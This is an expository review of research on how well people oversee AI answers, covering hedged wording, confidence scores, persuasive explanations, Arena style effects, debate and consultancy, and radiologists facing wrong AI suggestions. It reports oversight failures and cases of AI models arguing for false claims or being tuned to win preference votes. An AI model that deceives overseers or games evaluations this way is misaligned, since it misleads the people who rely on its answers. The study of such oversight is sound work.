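|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges track errors | 15 of 25 | 9 of 75 | 37.5% | 87% |
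| Hedges spread evenly | 6 of 25 | 18 of 75 | 75% | 75% |

An overseer who rejects every hedged answer rejects 24 answers in each case. In the first case, she avoids 15 errors and loses 9 correct answers. In the second, she avoids 6 errors and loses 18 correct answers. If she can check the hedged answers instead of rejecting them, needless doubt takes up her time, because she checks 9 correct answers in the first case and 18 in the second.

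Overseers could also learn to ignore hedges that are unrelated to whether an answer is correct. An overseer who finds that three in four answers are correct, hedged or not, has no reason to treat the hedged ones differently. She may then miss a later hedge that matters.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much readers would gain if the model hedged more when it was more likely to be wrong. They kept only the ratings from their second experiment for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when that confidence was low, and compared people with the model. In the table, the calibration gap is again people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's area under the curve minus people's.

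| Model | Calibration gap, ordinary → matched wording | Discrimination gap, ordinary → matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 → 0.046 | 0.162 → 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.137 → 0.071 | 0.144 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.024 → −0.030 | 0.188 → 0.092 |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed the gap between how well people judged whether its answers were correct and how well its own confidence scores predicted this. With GPT-4o mini, people were even better calibrated than the model.

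These figures are somewhat optimistic. Nobody used a system with matched wording, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, people's area under the curve was 0.694 with the best cut-offs and 0.649 averaged over all the cut-offs tried. Both are higher than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

Matched wording helped participants in the multiple-choice experiments judge the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the questions more accurate. Most had no knowledge of their own to draw on. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An overseer can use a hedge to decide which answers to check, but she still needs a source to correct them.

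### Words or numbers?

A developer who has a good estimate of the model's confidence must still decide how to express it. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often prefer words and find them more intuitive, and that numbers are more precise but easy to misread, even for experts.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer after reading different phrases. Nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 92% relied on "I'm completely sure it's". Only 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", but 84% relied on "I'm pretty confident it's", although many writers would use the two interchangeably. Each experiment had only 25 participants, so that gap is 13 people versus 21, and the exact figures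 would probably change in a larger sample.

Developers could choose phrases by testing what readers take them to mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read sentences saying that a named person believed something was, for example, "likely", and estimated the probability that person had in mind. The researchers used statements that participants could not easily verify, so that participants' own beliefs would not affect their estimates. The estimates for each phrase varied, so even a carefully chosen phrase will mislead some readers.

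Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but they don't guarantee better decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a percentage for the whole answer, one for each step of the reasoning, or one for each word, with uncertain words shaded red.

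None of these displays reliably changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The scores came from the model, and the researchers note that they often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. Scores for individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without scores). A likely reason is that these scores measure how predictable a word was rather than whether the claim is true, so a fluent but false claim can appear with little red.

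When people saw scores for the reasoning steps, they clicked on the AI's sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But the same model produced the scores and the answer, so people who relied on the scores were relying on the AI's assessment of its own work.

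The group that saw one percentage per answer may have doubted correct answers needlessly. They accepted fewer of the correct answers than the group without scores did (76.6% compared with 82.7%). They also accepted more of the wrong ones (55.1% compared with 51.7%). Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges raised accuracy and these percentages did not, but that does not show that words work better than numbers. The two experiments used different models and participants, and only the hedges were assigned at random. A fair comparison would express the same confidence estimates in words and in numbers for the same answers, and would repeat the test with estimates that predict errors well and estimates that do not.

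## Why do tidy explanations persuade people of wrong answers?

Even without a stated confidence level, an AI system can persuade people by explaining its answer. People find explanations satisfying for qualities that have little to do with truth, such as simplicity and technical detail, and a language model can supply these as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's answers, both correct and wrong. Explanations can reduce overreliance, but only when they make errors easier to find.

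### What makes an explanation satisfying

In experiments that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants diagnosed imaginary aliens with two symptoms. They could attribute the symptoms to one disease that caused both, or to two diseases that each caused one. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, they strongly preferred the single disease.

Preferring one cause to two is reasonable without further information, but many participants still preferred one after Lombrozo gave them figures that favoured the pair. Suppose 1% of aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, and 15% have each of the two diseases that cause only one. If those two diseases are independent, 15% × 15% = 2.25% of aliens have both, so the pair is more than twice as likely as the single disease. Participants favoured the pair only when the evidence for it was disproportionately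 strong or unambiguous. Those who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

People also tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked, they rated their understanding lower. In later studies, the drop was much smaller or absent for facts such as capital cities and for film plots, so people weren't equally overconfident about everything.

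Rozenblit and Keil studied how well people thought they understood things they already knew about, rather than explanations they had just read. But an overseer who easily follows an AI's explanation may similarly overestimate how well they understand it, and trying to restate it from memory might reveal the gaps.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that irrelevant detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying. Participants read about psychological findings, such as people's tendency to assume that others know what they know, along with explanations that were either good or only restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the explanation. Mentioning the brain made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

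Later experiments mostly support this result. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced it in 2015 and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect, which was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than how convincing it was. An overseer may therefore like an explanation more than they believe it, and a developer who asks raters only which answer they like better would not see the difference.

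### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Lombrozo later worked on *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot explanations. It defines an explanation as the supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at it. Sunnie Kim, the first author, also led the 2024 experiment on hedged medical answers.

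In June 2024, sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT-4o to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could ask follow-up questions but not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. Their average confidence in these 9 answers was 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer.

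Participants then tried the same questions again with prompts that asked ChatGPT to explain step by step, give sources or say why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. Some said getting more information, or seeing ChatGPT repeat itself, had made them more confident.

Participants were more likely to avoid ChatGPT's errors when they checked sources or noticed a contradiction. In one question, they had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer but found the mistake after checking the sources. Across both rounds, participants reached a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources.

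Because they had so few participants, Kim and colleagues used these observations only to decide what to test in a larger, preregistered experiment. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model. Half the responses were wrong. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources.

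| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask more when Theta was right | Wanted to ask more when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with both. When responses included no sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as the one for right answers (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

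The explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether Theta was right or wrong. We would expect this if an explanation satisfies the need for closure, but a bare "yes" also leaves more to ask about. Kim and colleagues did not measure need for closure, so they couldn't test whether people with a strong need for it stopped asking sooner.

Without sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by only 4.6 percentage points, which by itself could be due to chance. However, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, 69.7% of those that had a contradictory one, and about 73% of those that had none. The average for all explanations therefore understates how persuasive the consistent ones were.

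In one contradictory response, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Several participants noticed, but overall people still accepted about seven in ten of the answers whose explanations contradicted them. Only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so these questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

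Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased agreement with correct ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may click more, which could explain some of this difference. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on questions where they opened a source and 1.1 minutes where they didn't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and broken or invented links would presumably help much less.

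The best format depends on how often the AI is right. For Theta, which was right half the time, average accuracy was highest with sources alone, at 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources with an explanation and 47.7% for an explanation alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, adding an explanation to the sources would raise accuracy once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Most of that gain would come from people agreeing with the AI more often, which is useful when it is usually right but doesn't help them find its errors.

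### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Researchers had already found similar effects with older systems. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. After screening, about 100 remained in each group. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so simply following it was not the best strategy.

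Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a short argument for logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its chosen answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the chosen answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero.

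One researcher wrote an argument for every possible answer to the logic questions, including the wrong ones, all in the same concise style. A reader who judged the arguments by their writing would have had little reason to prefer the one for the right answer.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its chosen answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and many said they had stopped paying attention to the AI.

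In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations written by a language model, GPT-3.5. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 used passages from Wikipedia to explain whether each claim was true, and was right 78% of the time. The table shows how often the crowdworkers judged the claims correctly.

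| What people saw | GPT-3.5's explanation was right | GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Those who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself, which fits what Kim and colleagues later found with more participants and a newer model.

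Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points when the original explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the original explanations are wrong. The exact break-even point is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, but GPT-3.5's error rate of 22% was well below it.

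Two-sided arguments also make people compare how persuasive each side is, and newer models can argue persuasively for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. They instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

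The explanations people find clearest are not always the most useful. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, 288 people decided on eight loan applications with help from an AI. Some saw which details of the application had influenced the AI most, which did not improve their accuracy. Others saw *counterfactual* explanations, which say what would have to change for the AI to reach a different decision. People found these harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them. They relied on the AI more when it was right, so the benefit does not seem to have come from catching its errors.

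### Headings, lists and length

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, provides evidence on layout from a very large number of votes. Visitors type a question, read answers from two AI models whose names they can't see, and vote for the one they think is better. The site ranks the AI models with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each a strength score and predicts that the stronger of two will win more often.

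In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of style to this calculation. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (effect of length × difference in length),

with similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. The difference in length is relative:

difference in length = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B),

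where a token is a word or part of a word. An answer of 520 tokens and one of 500 differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. If two models were equally strong and the effect of length were 1 (a made-up value), the model whose answers were twice as long would win 58% of votes.

Correcting for style changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold type or lists.

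Longer answers may contain better reasoning, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a list can make an answer easier to check, so these votes don't prove that people prefer length for its own sake. Correcting for style could remove some of that real benefit, and it leaves other differences between models in place. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes GPT-4o-mini's habit of using lists and line breaks, but also notes that Claude refused more requests, which people dislike for reasons other than style. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence that longer explanations make answers more believable, because they varied the length themselves.

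Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis, added controls for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the correction, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), so its drop is unsurprising.

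A vote on Arena doesn't record whether the winning answer was true, so these analyses can't establish that good formatting hides errors. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, provides more direct evidence. Crowdworkers and experts compared answers with deliberate flaws, and they rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This suggests that evaluators penalize visible flaws more than false content, but it doesn't show how much headings or bold type affect their ratings.

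### When explanations reduce overreliance

People may accept wrong explanations because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. If so, making the check easier should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people in total (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022).

Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

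In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In small mazes, seeing the path made no difference, presumably because people could easily solve those themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. They overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. When the researchers made the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent also reduced overreliance, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

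This doesn't contradict the studies in which explanations made people accept more errors. Every wrong suggestion crossed a wall, and anyone who followed the highlighted path could see where. But a language model can give a false answer with a consistent explanation, and a reader without other information may find nothing wrong. The contradiction about Brazil was detectable, like a path through a wall, but readers had to compare two populations to see it, and most did not.

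An explanation is likely to help an overseer when checking it takes much less effort than working out the answer, and when a wrong answer would leave a flaw in the explanation that the overseer can recognise.

### A tidy explanation and a checkable one

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much of her $1,200 deposit she should get back. She uploads her landlord's invoices, which charge $120 for cleaning, $180 for a door and $45 for electricity. She is owed $855 if all three charges are valid, but the chatbot tells her $755.

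An explanation that is only tidy might have the headings "Your rights", "Deductions" and "Result". It would say that landlords may deduct reasonable costs for cleaning, repairs and unpaid bills, and that she is owed **$755** after these deductions. Each sentence sounds plausible, but none contains a number she can compare with the invoices. To check the result, she has to find the charges and do the calculation herself, which takes 10 minutes.

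A checkable explanation would be a single line:

$1,200 − $120 (cleaning) − $180 (door) − $45 (electricity) = $755.

She can add up the charges in a minute and see that the result should be $855. If she values her time at $1 a minute and the error would cost her $100, the 10-minute check is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 10%, while the one-minute check is worthwhile above 1%.

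The single line makes only some errors easy to find. Suppose the chatbot had subtracted correctly, but the door had only normal wear, which the law did not let the landlord charge for. The tenant would be owed $1,035, yet the arithmetic in the explanation would still correctly give $855. To find this error, she would need the rule on normal wear and a link to a reliable source for it. She would also have to open the link, which participants in the experiment with Theta did only about a quarter of the time.

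## Do expertise and research time protect overseers?

Checking a source takes time and often the expertise to know what to look for, but having plenty of either doesn't guarantee that overseers will catch most of an AI system's errors. Lay people who had 20 minutes to research each question did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones did, but in one experiment even they misjudged more than half of the cases the AI got wrong.

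### Twenty minutes of research

For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to check GPT-4's answers. Each freelancer worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The researchers wrote or reworded them so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

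GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they stated how likely each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

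One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The guidance suggested looking up both words, and a dictionary is enough to check them. It is harder to look up whether a court would admit a piece of hearsay, because the rule has several exceptions and a lay person has to work out which apply.

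Participants with the guidance answered 73% of questions correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. Participants may still have rejected some answers, because someone who caught four of GPT-4's errors and wrongly rejected four of its correct answers would also have scored 75%.

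The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. People with the guidance were less convinced by GPT-4's correct answers than people without it, and just as convinced by its wrong ones.

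In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that all participants earned $17.50 per question. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% compared with 74%, p = 0.027). For a second wave of 39, the researchers added $15 for each correct answer and allowed people to research for longer than 20 minutes, though few did. The guidance group scored 75% and the other group 74%. The bonus may have made people more careful, but the researchers changed the instructions at the same time, and the second wave was small. Even with the bonus, neither group did better than it would have by accepting everything.

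### When finding nothing counts as confirmation

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, but their confidence rose more when it was right. Between their first and last estimates, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. For example, if the odds on a wrong answer had tripled, the odds on a right one would have grown about sixfold. Participants could therefore partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

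Their written explanations suggest why. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, who had wrongly concluded that a court would admit some hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another followed all of the research prompts, found nothing that contradicted GPT-4's answer, and decided that the answer must be right. A third understood too little of the law to reach a view and knowingly deferred to GPT-4 because it was usually correct.

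Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but how strong it is depends on the search. Suppose a lawyer believes that an answer has a 75% chance of being right. Her search would turn up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she finds none, the odds that the answer is right become

(75 / 25) × (95 / 60) = 4.75 to 1,

or about 83%. A lay person may search for just as long but recognise a contradiction in only 10% of wrong answers. If he finds none, the odds are (75 / 25) × (95 / 90), or about 3.2 to 1, which is 76%. He has learned almost nothing, although his 20 minutes may have felt as productive as hers.

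If people correctly weigh what they find, research should also lower their average confidence in wrong answers. The lawyer's confidence would rise to 83% for the 60% of wrong answers where she found no contradiction and fall to 27% for the other 40%, for an average of about 60%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to finding support for some part of GPT-4's reasoning.

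Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because reading GPT-4's answer had given participants a belief to confirm. That is plausible, but the web may also have misled people just as it had misled GPT-4. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do the research before seeing the AI's answer.

The closest comparison is a separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of those participants. People who saw GPT-4's answers mostly scored close to 75%, as GPT-4 did. Its answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest. This is only a hint, because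 the group had just ten people and they were not randomly assigned. If the effect is real, organisations should let their best checkers work on a question before seeing the AI's answer.

### Catching errors or filling in gaps

An influential earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It used a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is more capable than the lay participants but less capable than experts. The experts can then check whether the participants got reliable answers from the model.

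Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant from Anthropic. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
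|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded by questioning the model skilfully. Some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between so that the model could not repeat itself. Others asked for basic facts before asking for an answer, which one participant said "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

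The experiment was small, with results from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions). This was reasonable because the design requires participants who know less than the model, but it means the results leave out the most capable overseers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which most overseers never do. Even with this feedback, they were somewhat overconfident on the exam questions when they used the model. Their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, going from about 3 points below their accuracy to about 5 points above it.

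Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they answered correctly and 5.6 for those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it does suggest a simpler explanation for the gains, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

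Some arithmetic shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 exam questions and guesses among four options on the other 57. She gets

43 + 57 × 25% ≈ 57

right. If she accepts the model's answer to those 57 questions instead, and the model gets 57% of them right, she gets

43 + 57 × 57% ≈ 75

right. These totals match the actual results for people alone and people with the model, although nobody in the example has checked anything. The match doesn't prove that participants behaved this way. It also assumes that the model does as well on the questions the person doesn't know as on the others, which may be generous.

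The strategy stops helping as models improve. Suppose a newer model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, including all 43 that the person knows. She catches none of its 10 errors, so together they score 90%, the same as the model alone.

This can't explain the results for the story questions, since nobody knew the stories in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants in that group checked the model's claims by asking it to quote the passage that contained the answer, or by searching the text for words it had mentioned. Unlike the freelancers researching contract law, they had a short text that contained the answer.

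### Hearing both sides

Lay overseers may do better if someone else looks for the errors. In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. This could help the judge if false claims are easier to refute than to defend.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The advisers could read the story, but the human judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software confirmed were genuine. Both papers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

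| Experiment | Advisers | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, many from a university debating team | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped in two of the three comparisons. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted little, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers, which judges rejected 87% of the time. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of its arguments and used the most persuasive, which may be why their debates worked better.

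Different comparison conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Recchia and colleagues. In both debate experiments, the researchers told the single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would have scored 50%. In Recchia and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave participants its own answer, an arrangement known as *open consultancy*. Participants who always agreed with it would have scored 75%, which is a much harder baseline for an oversight method to improve on.

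The results from human advisers show how much this matters. Judges were fooled by 40% of the advisers who defended a wrong answer, so they were right in 60% of those cases. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was. Suppose they behaved the same way with an adviser who was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be

90% × 88% + 10% × 60% ≈ 85%,

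slightly better than the 84% they achieved with debates, and they would have done better still, at 90%, by always agreeing. In practice, judges who knew that an adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, and so catch fewer of its errors.

An adviser who defends wrong answers half the time is a reasonable model of an AI system that may be trying to deceive its overseer. Open consultancy is closer to the everyday case of a system that is usually right and makes honest mistakes. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy.

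The researchers had tried a very short debate themselves in a preliminary experiment. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 and could not consult other sources. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four (75%) correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5. Those who first read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments mainly helped on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

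Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat, so the participant may not have caught any error. In another 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. This works only as long as a model contradicts itself when it is wrong.

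Debate also gives judges more to weigh, but they sometimes decide before hearing it. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. This looks like the "seizing" that a high need for closure would predict, but the researchers did not measure need for closure, and only a handful of debates fit the pattern. Judges who said they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people were right 88% of the time.

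The judges in both experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand, so these studies can't show whether debate protects against confirmation bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer. Its judges either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and they assessed factual claims on that topic. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence still grew after a debate, but by 9.9%, compared with 20.0% after consultancy.

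### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Unlike the freelancers, specialists can examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

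| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at such cases could not tell which of its radiologists can catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy was still about 37 percentage points lower than when it was right.

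The table compares how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone. The wrong suggestions were also unusually common, at 30% of the later cases, and came right after a run of ten correct ones. The results show how radiologists react to a suggestion they have learned to trust, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Extensive experience seemed to protect readers completely in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI's marks, but only 23.3% of the time with them. The share fell from 60.0%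 to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

Each of these percentages comes from only 30 ratings, so the very experienced group may have been more affected than it appears. A difference between the tasks could also matter. A mark on a scan shows the reader where to look, and someone who has seen many harmless variations can recognise one. A suggested category summarises the whole image, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to work out what the AI might have seen. Pathologists estimating tumour cells by eye also had to judge a whole image, and experience made them only a little less reliant on the AI.

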